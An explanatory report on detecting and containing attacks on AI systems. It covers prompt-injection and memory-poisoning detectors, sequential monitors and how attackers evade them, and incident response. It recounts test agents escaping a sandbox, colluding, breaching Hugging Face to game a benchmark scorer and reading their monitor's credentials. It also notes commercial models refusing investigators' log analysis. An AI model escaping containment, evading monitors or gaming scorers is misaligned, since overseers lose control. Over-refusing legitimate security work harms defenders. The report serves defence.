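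Looking for suspicious use of memory instead of suspicious notes doesn't necessarily solve this. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) tested such a detector on 4,160 harmless sessions with 13 models. The agents' task was to recall relevant facts from memory and email a status report to their team. The detector raised a false alarm in 24.7% of sessions where recall was optional and 57.6% of those where it was required. It flagged any session in which the agent recalled something before sending a message, which useful assistants do routinely. An earlier evaluation missed this because it measured false alarms on poisoned sessions where the attack had failed, not on ordinary ones.

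### Reports from users and outsiders

CoSAI recommends channels for staff reports, user complaints and vendor alerts. For some attacks, a complaint will come before any automatic alert. Suppose a planted review makes the assistant send shoppers to a fraudulent payment page. If 20 shoppers an hour receive the link and one in 50 reports it, the first report comes on average from the 50th shopper, about two and a half hours after the first shopper received the link. A "report this answer" button that doubled the reporting rate would bring the first report 75 minutes sooner on average.

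User reports reveal an attack only if the person who sees the output objects to it. During the 80-minute leak, the attacker read the records, and the customers they belonged to saw nothing. Someone who has just jailbroken a model also has no reason to report it.

Outside researchers can find problems that cause no visible harm yet. Their help matters most when training data has been poisoned, because somebody has to come across the input that triggers the bad behaviour. They also need a reporting address that somebody checks, since a report that sat in a general support inbox over a weekend would add two days to R.

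### Why an accurate detector raises mostly false alerts

Suppose a provider handles a million sessions a day, of which 100 are attacks. Its detector catches 95% of attacks and has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, meaning that it flags one harmless session in a thousand. The daily totals are:

```
true alerts:       100 × 0.95  = 95
false alerts:  999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
```

Fewer than one alert in eleven is real. The detector is good, but harmless sessions outnumber attacks by 10,000 to one, so even a tiny false-alarm rate produces more false alerts than true ones. Catching every attack would add five true alerts without removing any false ones. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500 harmless sessions. At five minutes each, reviewing the current alerts would take 91 hours of work a day, and real attacks would wait in the same queue as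 the false alarms.

A second, slower check on every alert can remove most of the false ones. If it confirms 90% of the real attacks and clears 99% of the false alerts, about 86 real alerts and 10 false ones remain. This requires the two checks to make different mistakes. If both flag the same harmless requests, the second check clears very few of them.

The provider may also not need to catch every attempt. If a detector catches just 5% of attempts, an attacker who makes 100 in a day, each worded differently, has only a 0.6% chance of getting them all through, and the first alert comes on the 20th attempt on average. A strict threshold with few false alarms may therefore be enough against a persistent attacker, but it is close to useless against one who needs only a single success or has found a wording that the detector always misses.

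### What production monitors achieve

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage monitor that Anthropic built to stop jailbreaks meant to get help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first stage is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity while it writes an answer. The probe sends anything suspicious to a second stage, a separate language model trained for the task, and the system combines the two scores. In tests on jailbreak attempts, the probe's judgements overlapped less with those of a separate classifier than two such classifiers' judgements did with each other. This greater independence makes a separate classifier more useful as a second check on the probe.

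Anthropic ran the system alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from December 2025, on live traffic but without blocking anyone. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries. That figure includes any real attacks, so false alarms were at most 0.05% of queries. The number of attacks the monitor missed in live traffic is unknown. People hired to break it made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious weakness. Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% with 0.38% for an earlier system, but they measured only 0.073% for their own version of that system in a side-by-side comparison. The improvement in false alarms is therefore probably much smaller than the 0.38% figure suggests.

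*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes similar work at Google DeepMind on requests for help with cyberattacks. Its findings informed the probes Google now runs in Gemini. Sending only the uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to a larger model produced fewer errors than using either the probe or the larger model alone. Harmless requests are harder to separate from attacks in this area, because security engineers testing their own company's systems ask much the same questions as intruders. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and the improved versions still did little to stop attackers who adapted to them.

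Prompt injection detectors have a less impressive record. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen of them in realistic conditions by replaying the tool calls of two agent benchmarks and having the detectors screen the results. One benchmark, τ-bench, simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. Liu added hostile instructions to its product names, as a marketplace seller could. This closely resembles the retailer's planted review.

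Liu tested a detector called PIGuard with its threshold set to allow 1% false alarms. It caught 95.1% of injections in BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and code, but only 52.7% in τ-bench and 2.1% in AgentDojo, which are both agent benchmarks. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete inputs from BIPIA, and Liu concludes that benchmark scores mostly measure how closely a test resembles the training data. At its normal setting, PIGuard also flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's harmless tool outputs. It gave the message "Password updated." a suspicion score of 1.00, the highest possible.

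A detector that Horizon-Labs trained on the kind of text agents receive did better, catching 82.2% of injections on AgentDojo and all of them on τ-bench. Liu's attacks did not adapt to the detectors, so these rates are upper bounds. A detector's false-alarm rate on one agent benchmark predicted its false-alarm rate on the other fairly well, but its detection rate did not carry over in the same way, so the retailer would have to test candidates on its own tool outputs.

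False alarms are also common when detectors screen retrieved documents. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports that its full set of defences wrongly flagged 5.7% of legitimate retrievals, mostly because technical documentation contains sentences that sound like commands. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) found that Meta's Prompt-Guard-86M detector flagged most harmless documents.

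| Detector and material | Attacks caught | False alarms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs, τ-bench tool outputs | 100% | 1% | Liu |
| PIGuard, τ-bench tool outputs | 53% | 1% | Liu |
| PIGuard, AgentDojo tool outputs | 2% | 1% | Liu |
| ProtectAI classifier, retrieved documents | 89% | 7% | *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* |
| Prompt-Guard-86M, retrieved documents | 90% | 69% | *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* |
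| Anthropic's two-stage monitor, live traffic | Unknown | At most 0.05% | Cunningham and colleagues |

Even the 1% false-alarm rate in Liu's tests is ten times the rate in the calculation above, and it applies to each tool output rather than each session. AgentDojo's tasks average 3.5 outputs, so up to 3.5% of harmless sessions could raise an alert, or 35,000 a day if there are a million sessions a day. Most of these detectors would be more useful as one signal among several than as alarms that page a responder on their own.

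*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) found that injection probes can pass standard tests by tracking how far the conversation has gone and how much text the agent has just read. These probes then raise false alarms at the same point in clean runs, which contain no injection. The paper recommends training probes on clean runs of the same tasks as well, along with harmless text that resembles an injection. Its evidence comes only from the AgentDojo benchmark.

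### Adding up weak evidence

In some attacks, no single session justifies an alert. A prompt that asks for careful data analysis is harmless, but thousands of such prompts from one account may be model extraction. The monitor has to add up weak evidence across sessions, and the theory of *quickest detection* shows how fast it can do so. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) surveys the field.

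The monitor sees a sequence of observations, which here are sessions. Up to some unknown moment they follow the pattern of normal use, and from then on they follow the pattern of the attack. Let γ be the tolerated average number of sessions between false alarms when there is no attack. Let *I* be the information per session, a measure of how strongly an average attack session points to an attack rather than normal use. Its unit is the nat, which comes from using natural logarithms. For large γ, the shortest achievable average delay is approximately:

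```
delay ≈ ln(γ) / I
```

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the theory to false statements in model output, explains the formula intuitively. The monitor needs ln(γ) nats of evidence to raise the alarm, and each observation supplies *I* nats. A session that supplies 0.05 nats is weak evidence, since it multiplies the odds of an attack by only about 1.05. At that rate, with one false alarm per 100,000 sessions, the monitor needs about 11.5 nats, so the delay is about 230 sessions.

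Allowing ten times as many false alarms would shorten the detection delay by only 46 sessions, because the delay depends on the logarithm of γ. Doubling the information per session, perhaps by logging tool calls as well as prompts, would shorten it by 115 sessions.

The cumulative sum (CUSUM) procedure can achieve this delay. It keeps a running score. For each session, it adds the logarithm of how many times more likely that session is under attack than under normal use. Ordinary sessions mostly lower the score, which resets to zero whenever it would go negative. A run of suspicious sessions raises the score, and an alarm goes off when it crosses a threshold. Setting the threshold at ln(γ) guarantees that false alarms stay within the monitor's budget. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that CUSUM matches the best possible delay as γ grows (*Beyond boundaries*, 2024).

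The time it takes for 230 sessions to accumulate depends on what the monitor tracks. It takes 20 seconds if the attack changes all the traffic of a service with a million sessions a day, but almost five days for a single account with 50 sessions a day. Either way, the service would have about ten false alarms a day in total, compared with 1,000 from the session-by-session detector.

The formula assumes that the patterns of normal use and of the attack are both known, that sessions are independent, and that the change is sudden and permanent. None of these assumptions fully holds for a retailer. A product recall can change what customers ask about overnight, and a new attack has no known pattern. The 230 sessions are therefore a best case. Halme and Koivunen describe a variant of CUSUM that accounts for harm that grows with time. It adds a constant to the score at every step and is optimal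 when the penalty for delay rises exponentially, as it does when harm keeps doubling.

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) tested a sequential monitor on streams of requests in which attacks made up a growing share. The monitor raised an alarm on all 100 attack streams, typically once attacks reached 11.5% of the traffic, and raised false alarms on 14 of 90 clean streams. In the example with 100 attacks in a million sessions, attacks are 0.01% of the traffic, less than a thousandth of that share. A monitor that treats all the traffic as one stream would probably miss them, so it needs to track individual accounts or groups of accounts.

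### Attackers who spread out or slow down

An attacker can evade an alarm that tracks individual accounts by spreading the traffic across many of them. Suppose 23,000 extraction sessions come from 230 accounts, 100 from each. At 0.05 nats per session, each account produces about 5 nats of evidence, less than half of what the alarm requires, so most of the accounts never set it off. If the same traffic came from a single account, it would set off the alarm after about 1% of the sessions. The provider can combine the evidence by grouping accounts that share a payment method, an internet address or a daily pattern of activity, if it finds the right groups.

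The attacker can also mix in innocent requests. If they make up half of an account's sessions, the information per session falls to roughly a quarter, because when each session gives only weak evidence, the information scales with the square of the attack's share of sessions. Detection then takes about 920 sessions instead of 230. Of these, 460 are attacks, so the attacker gets twice as many attack sessions before the alarm but needs four times as many sessions in total.

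Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, study an attacker who knows γ, the average time between false alarms, and stays closer to normal behaviour the larger it is. The detection delay can then grow in proportion to γ rather than its logarithm. Making false alarms ten times rarer can therefore make the delay ten times longer, compared with about 20% longer against an ordinary attacker. Staying close to normal also limits the harm the attacker does in each session, so Ramtin and colleagues measure damage as the delay multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the attacker's behaviour gets closer to normal. An attacker with a deadline may not have time for such a slow attack.

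### Anthropic's extraction disclosure

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of extracting the capabilities of its Claude models in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). *Distillation* means training one model on another's outputs, which is common and legitimate when a company uses its own models. According to the post, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax generated more than 13 million of them, Moonshot over 3.4 million and DeepSeek over 150,000. Lichtenberg (2026) reports these claims in Fortune as Anthropic's allegations.

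The prompts were often harmless on their own. Anthropic quotes one that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst, and says variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Their volume, repetitive structure and narrow focus set them apart from normal use. In DeepSeek's case, the accounts also shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic. Anthropic linked the campaigns to the companies through IP addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, reports from other firms that had seen the same activity.

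Grouping accounts mattered because a single account can have too little traffic for a monitor to detect the attack. The 16 million exchanges were spread across 24,000 accounts, an average of about 670 each. If each exchange carried 0.05 nats, an illustrative figure, a monitor on an average account would raise the alarm after about 230 exchanges, a third of the way through. If half of the account's traffic were unrelated, the monitor would need about 920 exchanges, more than the account's 670, and would usually miss the account. One network that resold access to Claude used this kind of cover, running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixing extraction requests with those of other customers.

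Anthropic says that it caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. The post gives no start dates, so D can't be calculated for any of the three campaigns. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. MiniMax was reacting to a product launch, not to being caught, but a provider should probably expect operators to adapt at a similar pace after it blocks something. Anthropic also reports that a new account replaces each one it bans. Unless the monitor connects the new account to the old one, the new account's score starts from zero.

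## Getting from an alert to a decision

In the second version of the retailer's incident, 65 of the 70 minutes between the alert and containment passed before anyone gave the order to stop.

An alert goes through several steps before anyone can give the order to stop an attack. Software or an analyst groups it with related alerts and assigns a severity. If the severity is high, the person on duty gets a page, acknowledges it, confirms that the attack is probably real and finds someone with the authority to stop it. Recording a timestamp at each step lets the team see how long each one took.

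| Step | Usual cause of delay | How it shows in the records | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouping | One attack sets off alerts in several tools | Separate tickets that turn out to share a session or account | Group automatically by session, account and document |
| Severity | The rule looks at each alert alone, or only at how certain it is | A correct alert with a low rank that nobody opened | Rank by the harm if the alert is true, and re-rank the whole group |
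| Paging | The alert goes to an inbox or chat channel | A long gap before the first page, mostly at night and on weekends | Page a named person on any day, and test the pager |
| Acknowledgement | The person is asleep, offline or tired of false alarms | Several pages with no reply | Page a deputy after five minutes |
| Confirmation | The analyst lacks the logs, or wants proof of the cause | A quick acknowledgement, then hours of queries and no order | A time limit, after which the team treats the attack as real |
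| Authority | Nobody knows who may switch the product off | Messages to one manager after another | A named owner and deputy, with authority granted in advance |

The retailer's leak might appear as an odd prompt in the input filter, a mismatched lookup in the tool log and a high query count at the database. Each alert looks minor on its own, so three analysts could each close one without noticing the leak. Grouping related alerts fixes this, but it can also hide an attack. If an analyst closes a group as a false alarm, nobody reads the alerts that join it later, so a new kind of alert should reopen the group.

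A severity rule based only on certainty gets some cases badly wrong. If an alert has a 10% chance of being the 600-records-a-minute leak, each minute of delay leaks 60 records on average. By contrast, a near-certain alert that one user got the assistant to write a rude poem can wait until morning.

A deputy reduces the number of missed pages. If the person on duty and the deputy each miss one page in five, both miss one in 25, provided their misses don't share a cause, such as a public holiday or a failed phone network. A responder can easily acknowledge a page without getting out of bed, and doing so usually stops the system from calling anyone else. The retailer should therefore record the responder's first real action separately from the acknowledgement.

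### How false alerts become delay

Confirming an alert takes time, and most alerts are false. Suppose one analyst can clear 12 alerts an hour, at an average of five minutes each. If 10 arrive an hour, the analyst has some slack, but alerts bunch up and each takes an average of 30 minutes from arrival to verdict. If 11.5 arrive an hour, each takes two hours. The formula is:

```
average time = 1 / (alerts cleared per hour − alerts arriving per hour)
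```

| Alerts arriving per hour | Average time per alert, waiting included |
|---|---|
| 6 | 10 minutes |
| 10 | 30 minutes |
| 11 | 1 hour |
| 11.5 | 2 hours |
| 12 or more | Grows without limit |

A 15% increase in alerts, from 10 to 11.5 an hour, quadruples the time from alert to decision, from 30 minutes to 120. Only five of those 120 minutes are spent working on the alert. The rest is waiting, and an alert about a real attack waits as long as a false one. Without anyone working faster, a filter that removed 1.5 false alerts an hour would shorten the response to a real attack by an hour and a half.

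The time per alert also varies widely. In this model, one alert in 20 takes more than three times the average, which is six hours at the higher rate.

These figures come from the simplest standard queueing model, which assumes a single analyst working without breaks and handling alerts in the order they arrive. Alerts arrive independently at a steady average rate. Checking times vary randomly, with many short checks and a few very long ones, and the queue has been running long enough to settle. Some of these assumptions make the estimate too high. If every check took exactly five minutes, the average delay would fall from two hours to about 63 minutes. At 11.5 alerts an hour, the average delay also takes days to reach two hours, so an analyst who starts each morning with no backlog will see shorter delays.

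Other assumptions make the model's estimate too low. A real attack can set off dozens of alerts at once, and an analyst may start the day with a backlog from the night before. Another assumption is that the analyst checks every alert with the same care, but someone facing a long queue may start closing alerts unread, which makes the response times look excellent. In the records, this appears as checks that take only a few seconds whenever the queue is long.

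Adding a second analyst cuts the average delay from two hours to about six and a half minutes, and leaves each analyst idle about half the time. A manager who sees that idle time as waste will be tempted to remove an analyst, but doing so would bring back the two-hour delay.

Handling alerts in order of severity is a cheaper way to shorten the delay for the most serious ones. Suppose that one of the 11.5 alerts an hour is high-severity, and the single analyst takes it as soon as the current check is finished. High-severity alerts then take about 10 minutes on average, while the average for the rest rises from 120 minutes to about 130. This works only if the ranking is right, because a real attack ranked low waits longer than it would without ranking.

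### Who may give the order

CoSAI's framework includes a responsibility table that separates who may take a model offline from who carries it out. At three in the morning these are often different people. The engineer on duty knows how to switch the assistant off but may not have permission, and the manager who can give permission may be asleep. For the retailer, such a table could look like this:

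| Action | May order it | Carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| End one customer's session | Analyst on duty | Analyst on duty |
| Turn off record lookups | Analyst on duty, who then informs the head of support | Engineer on duty |
| Take the assistant offline | Head of support or deputy, or the analyst on duty if neither answers within 10 minutes | Engineer on duty |

The 10-minute clause probably matters more than the names, because without it the response time depends on whether one manager's phone is on. The clause limits the search for permission to 10 minutes, even if nobody answers. The retailer also has to promise not to punish an analyst who uses the clause and turns out to be wrong, or analysts won't use it.

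### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for anyone to download. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Both companies later published detailed accounts, so outsiders can follow much of how each one responded.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether an agent can find and exploit flaws in software. It had turned off the usual safeguards and placed the agents in an environment meant to have no open internet access, but they got out. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), based on an examination of the agents' records at OpenAI's offices, estimates that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents' main aim seems to have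 been to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked so they could fool it. Hugging Face's responders did not know any of this at the time.

Hugging Face published its reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Its summary, reproduced in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 recovered actions between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July (all times are UTC). The agents spent the first two days mostly on other companies' machines. Hugging Face later clarified that the whole campaign lasted about four and a half days, including about two and a half inside its own systems (Dubach, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*). noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the number of actions for each day.

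| Day | Actions recovered | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving the test environment, setting up a base outside it |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | Entering Hugging Face and spreading between its systems |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | Using stolen credentials on the internal network |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data, until Hugging Face cut off access |

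The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, compiled a post-mortem with Hugging Face's input. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) summarises it as describing two days of reconnaissance, a quiet day and a final day of intense activity. The daily counts peak on the third of five days, which doesn't fit that summary. The counts are more reliable because they come from the recovered logs.

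### The alert that paged nobody

Hugging Face's monitoring detected the attack by correlating several security signals, which the company sorts with language models, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026). Anzenna's *the agent was cheating on a test*, a security vendor's post that quotes the later timeline, adds that the software had assembled "a coherent attack signal" but failed to raise its severity, so it never paged the person on call. noze interprets the same timeline to mean that correlation was missing, but agrees that the alerts did not get the severity they needed. Anzenna's version is probably right, because it matches Hugging Face's earlier disclosure.

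So grouping worked, and the alert was most likely delayed at the severity step. The agents entered on a Saturday, when staff were least likely to read a low-ranked alert. Hugging Face wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests its staff noticed on Monday 13 July, the day they cut off access.

The responders closed the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials. They also recovered some of the agents' logs from the outside machine the agents had used as a base. They did this without knowing who was running the agents. Help Net Security reports that Hugging Face contained the breach before OpenAI made contact.

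Hugging Face also says it has improved its detection and alerting so that a high-severity signal now pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. That fixes the weekend delay, but it would not have helped with this alert if the software had again rated it low severity, and Hugging Face doesn't say what changed in the ranking. The obvious test is to replay July's signals through the new system and check that it pages someone.

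### The models that refused

To find out what the agents had done, Hugging Face's staff had to go through more than 17,000 logged events. They first tried using commercial AI models hosted by their suppliers for this. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the suppliers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. noze identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable, both made by Anthropic.

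The team switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on the company's own machines. Hugging Face says the work took hours instead of the usual days, and that running the model locally kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. The model also helped decode data the agents had scrambled. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets the agents had taken, and the team found the rest after working out how to unscramble them. A responder who relied on the simple search would have left the other three-quarters valid.

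The published accounts don't report how long the refusals held the team up, or that they delayed cutting off access, so Help Net Security overstates the case when it concludes that effective defence would have been impossible without leaving the commercial models. Most of the delay probably came during the investigation, where a late answer leaves a stolen key valid for longer. An analyst who uses a hosted model to confirm alerts could get the same refusal before containment, and the delay would then count towards R.

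Hugging Face advises other companies to prepare for an incident by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves. It had the staff and hardware to set one up during its own incident, but the retailer probably doesn't. The retailer could rent a suitable server in advance, or ask its provider whether verified responders can get an exemption. Either way, it should test the arrangement on logs from an old attack, since a model that answers ordinary questions may still refuse to analyze attack logs.

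### What OpenAI saw

Axios reported in 2026 that OpenAI, the operator, saw warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face breach. The details come from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date | Signal | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet | The report describes no response |
| Saturday 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged scanning of the internal network | On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the test need not stop |
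| Sunday 5 July | An alert, after a server that supplies software packages had failed | Responders found that agents had taken control of the server, rebuilt it and restarted the tests on 7 July |
| Thursday 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| Sunday 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity | Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |

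On-call staff investigated the alert of 27 June, correctly identified its source, and found that agents were using the package server as a message board. They then decided that the test could continue, and a better paging system would not have changed that decision. Eight days passed before OpenAI took the server offline, and by then agents had administrator control of it. According to the report, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not realise on 5 and 6 July that the message board existed or why it mattered. The on-call staff had found it a week earlier, so either the information was lost on its way to the leaders or nobody saw its importance.

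Stopping the test on 27 June might not have protected Hugging Face. In the July escape, the agents used a different flaw in the same server, and they were back on the internet on 8 July, less than two days after responders brought the rebuilt server online. A short pause followed by a similar repair would probably have ended the same way. To prevent the attack, OpenAI would have had to keep the tests stopped until somebody understood that the agents were working together.

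D was about 11 and a half days, measured from that second escape to the alert on 19 July. By then the agents had been out of Hugging Face's systems for almost a week. Republic World's *OpenAI Misses Week‑Long Breach as Rogue AI Agent Hacks Company Systems*, which carries a Reuters report, dates the first communication between the companies to around 20 July, while OpenAI dates it to 17 July. Both dates may be right if Reuters' sources meant the first conversation about OpenAI's part in the attack. OpenAI says the companies linked OpenAI to the attack on 20 July, when its responders found stolen Hugging Face credentials and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. OpenAI also told Reuters that the report contained several inaccuracies but did not name them.

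The harm from delay is easiest to see in the response on 19 July. The alert fired at 12:03, but responders didn't begin stopping the tests until 17:37. At 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets belonging to OpenAI, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. An hour later, the agents took control of one of the underlying machines. An order to stop the tests, given by 13:00, would have come before both events.

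OpenAI has since written rules that would require such an order for some alerts. It is expanding software that reads its models' written reasoning and actions, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the paged teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Paged responders can also end the experiment themselves. This changes the default from 27 June, when the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it.

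If the rule had applied on 19 July, with 30 minutes for the notification and 30 for the decision, the tests would have stopped at about 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the secrets. This assumes that the alert would have counted as severe and that responders would have known which test to stop, although they linked the alert to ExploitGym only later. The rule will also cause false stops, but these do less harm to OpenAI than to the retailer because OpenAI can restart an internal test.

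OpenAI says that the new monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI made the claim already knowing what to look for, and someone would still have had to decide how to respond to the page. The June alert also got a prompt investigation. According to a co-author's summary published by SANS, a security training organisation, the Cloud Security Alliance's post-mortem also recommends giving agents named human owners and granting in advance the authority to shut them down. This would help most if the owner had no stake in finishing the test.

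### What an earlier page could have saved

OpenAI's report includes timestamps for the attack on Hugging Face. The table measures time from 04:38 on Saturday 11 July, when an agent first obtained secrets from a production machine. The time of administrator access comes from noze, and the time of the last action comes from the summary that Schneier reproduces.

| Event | Time since the first leak |
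|---|---|
| An agent shares the stolen credentials with the others | 26 min |
| Agents run their first command on a production machine | 11 h 29 min |
| Agents take a key to the internal network | 15 h 40 min |
| Agents gain administrator access to several clusters | 18 h 5 min |
| Agents take production database credentials | 35 h 40 min |
| Agents download the company's source code | 44 h 12 min |
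| Last recovered action | 57 h 36 min |

No team of people could reliably have stopped the agents from sharing the first credentials, because 26 minutes is too little time to read the alert, understand it and act. The rest of the attack moved more slowly. If the first command on a production machine had paged someone, and containment had followed within an hour, the agents would have been shut out after about 12.5 hours instead of 57.5, before they got the network key, the administrator access or the source code. This assumes the responders would also have revoked the credentials the agents were already sharing.

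If harm is measured by what the agents took, an earlier page could probably have prevented most of it. The number of actions is a poor guide to that harm, because the agents took the source code on Monday, when only 6% of the actions occurred.

The harm to customers was limited even without the page. The only customer content the agents read was five datasets that appeared to hold benchmark problems and solutions, and Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models or datasets. Faster containment would mainly have protected some of the company's own secrets and spared it much of the work of replacing credentials and rebuilding machines. It would also have removed a large risk, because an attacker who wanted to do damage could have used the same access to tamper with files that other companies download.

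The two companies' accounts don't fully agree on what happened to the source code. OpenAI reports that agents downloaded four private code repositories, modified one of them, and proposed a change that nobody merged. noze, summarising Hugging Face's timeline, reports that a review found no unauthorised changes, but its summary doesn't mention the downloads.

Other gaps make the estimate less certain. Hundreds of agents took part and had found more than one way in, so some might have returned after an early containment. Wijk and colleagues also found that many agents' runs ended early on Sunday 12 July, for reasons they could not determine, so the attack may have been weakening before Hugging Face acted. In that case, the table shows how much harm a faster response would have prevented but gives little indication of how much more harm the Monday containment prevented.

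The most important missing figure is the time at which Hugging Face's software assembled its attack signal, which none of the published accounts gives. If that happened on Saturday, the company had the warning for about two days, nearly all of the delay was in response, and a page would have prevented the agents from taking most of what they took. If it happened on Monday morning, the delay was mostly in detection, and a page would have saved a few hours at most. The company's promise of paging on any day suggests that the signal was there during the weekend.

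## Choosing and carrying out containment

In both versions of the retailer's incident, carrying out the decision took only five minutes, assuming that a working switch already existed and the engineer on duty knew which one to use.

### The actions, from narrow to broad

The table lists the usual containment actions, roughly in order of how much of the service each one affects. The times are rough estimates for a retailer that has already built the controls. Without those controls, most of these actions would take hours.

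| Action | Takes effect in | Can staff undo it? | Cost to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit request rates | Seconds | Yes, at once | Slower service, mostly for heavy users |
| Block an account | Seconds | Yes, at once | One customer loses the assistant |
| Disable a tool | Seconds to minutes | Yes, at once | The assistant can't do one job, such as finding orders |
| Revoke credentials | Seconds, or when old tokens expire | No, staff must issue new ones | Everything that uses the credential fails |
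| Quarantine a document source | Minutes | Yes | Some questions get no answer |
| Reset memory | Minutes | Only from a saved copy | The assistant forgets earlier conversations |
| Return to an earlier model | Minutes to hours | Yes | Old faults come back |
| Switch to a fallback | Minutes | Yes | Scripted answers, or a queue for human staff |
| Shut down | Seconds to minutes | Yes, but a restart may take hours | No assistant at all |

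Each action also leaves some attacks running, and each depends on something the retailer has to build in advance.

| Action | What it fails to stop | What to build beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Limit request rates | Harm that needs few requests, such as one large export | Limits per account and per tool that staff can change at once |
| Block an account | Planted documents, attackers with spare accounts | A way to find related accounts |
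| Disable a tool | Harm through other tools, calls already sent | A separate switch for each tool |
| Revoke credentials | Use of data already taken, other stolen keys | A separate, short-lived credential for each agent |
| Quarantine a document source | Copies in caches, memory and open conversations | A source label on every passage, and a clean backup |
| Reset memory | Poison that the assistant reads again from the same document | Dated copies of the memory |
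| Return to an earlier model | Planted documents, stolen keys | The old model, tested and ready to run |
| Switch to a fallback | Attackers who hold stolen keys | A fallback with its own credentials and enough staff |
| Shut down | Queued orders, stolen keys, copies running elsewhere | A control outside the assistant's reach, and a block on restarts |

The best choice is usually the narrowest action that blocks the path by which harm leaves the system. If the assistant is leaking records through the lookup tool, disabling that tool stops the leak whether the hostile instruction came from the chat box, a review or a stored note. CoSAI instead matches containment to the system's design, with memory resets for models that have memory and source quarantine for those that retrieve documents. Those actions target the place that holds the hostile instruction, so the team has to find that place first.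 For a bare model, one of CoSAI's suggestions is to lower the temperature, which controls how random the output is. This won't help much against an injection that already works on most attempts.

Revoking a credential can leave an attacker with access for a while, because many services exchange a key for a temporary token and afterwards check only the token. If tokens last an hour, an attacker who obtained one just before the retailer revoked the key can keep reading records for most of that hour. With five-minute tokens, that access would end within five minutes. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises giving each agent its own identity and limited, short-lived credentials, according to SC Media UK. Separate identities also let the retailer cut off the assistant without affecting other systems. If the retailer's website uses the same database key as the assistant, revoking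 that key takes the website down too, which is worse than shutting down only the assistant.

### What a shutdown leaves running

The NCSC also wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" on an agent quickly, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*. But switching off an agent doesn't cancel actions it has already started. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has sent a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may leave the payment pending or completed, so staff have to check the payment system as well. At the retailer, someone should freeze the refund queue at the same time as the assistant. The 24-hour hold on refunds described earlier gives that person a day to do it.

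A stopped agent may also start running again, because software that manages servers often restarts failed programs automatically. DQ Channels' *CrowdStrike introduces AI Kill Switch* (2026) describes a product that lets an authorised administrator stop a running agent, prevent it from launching again and cut off its access to the company network. The product currently stops the agent at a gateway that the agent's traffic passes through, and the ability to stop it on the machine itself is still planned. According to Gulf News, the NCSC similarly advises that emergency controls may have to break the links between agents and the machines running their models, because ending the agent's own process may not be enough.

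An agent that can reach its off switch might disable it, so Japan's AI Safety Institute recommends an isolated control interface with higher privileges than the system it controls. The concern is practical, since agents in OpenAI's tests in July read credentials for the monitoring tool that had just flagged them. OpenAI's lessons from that incident include keeping prevention, detection and mitigation controls independent.

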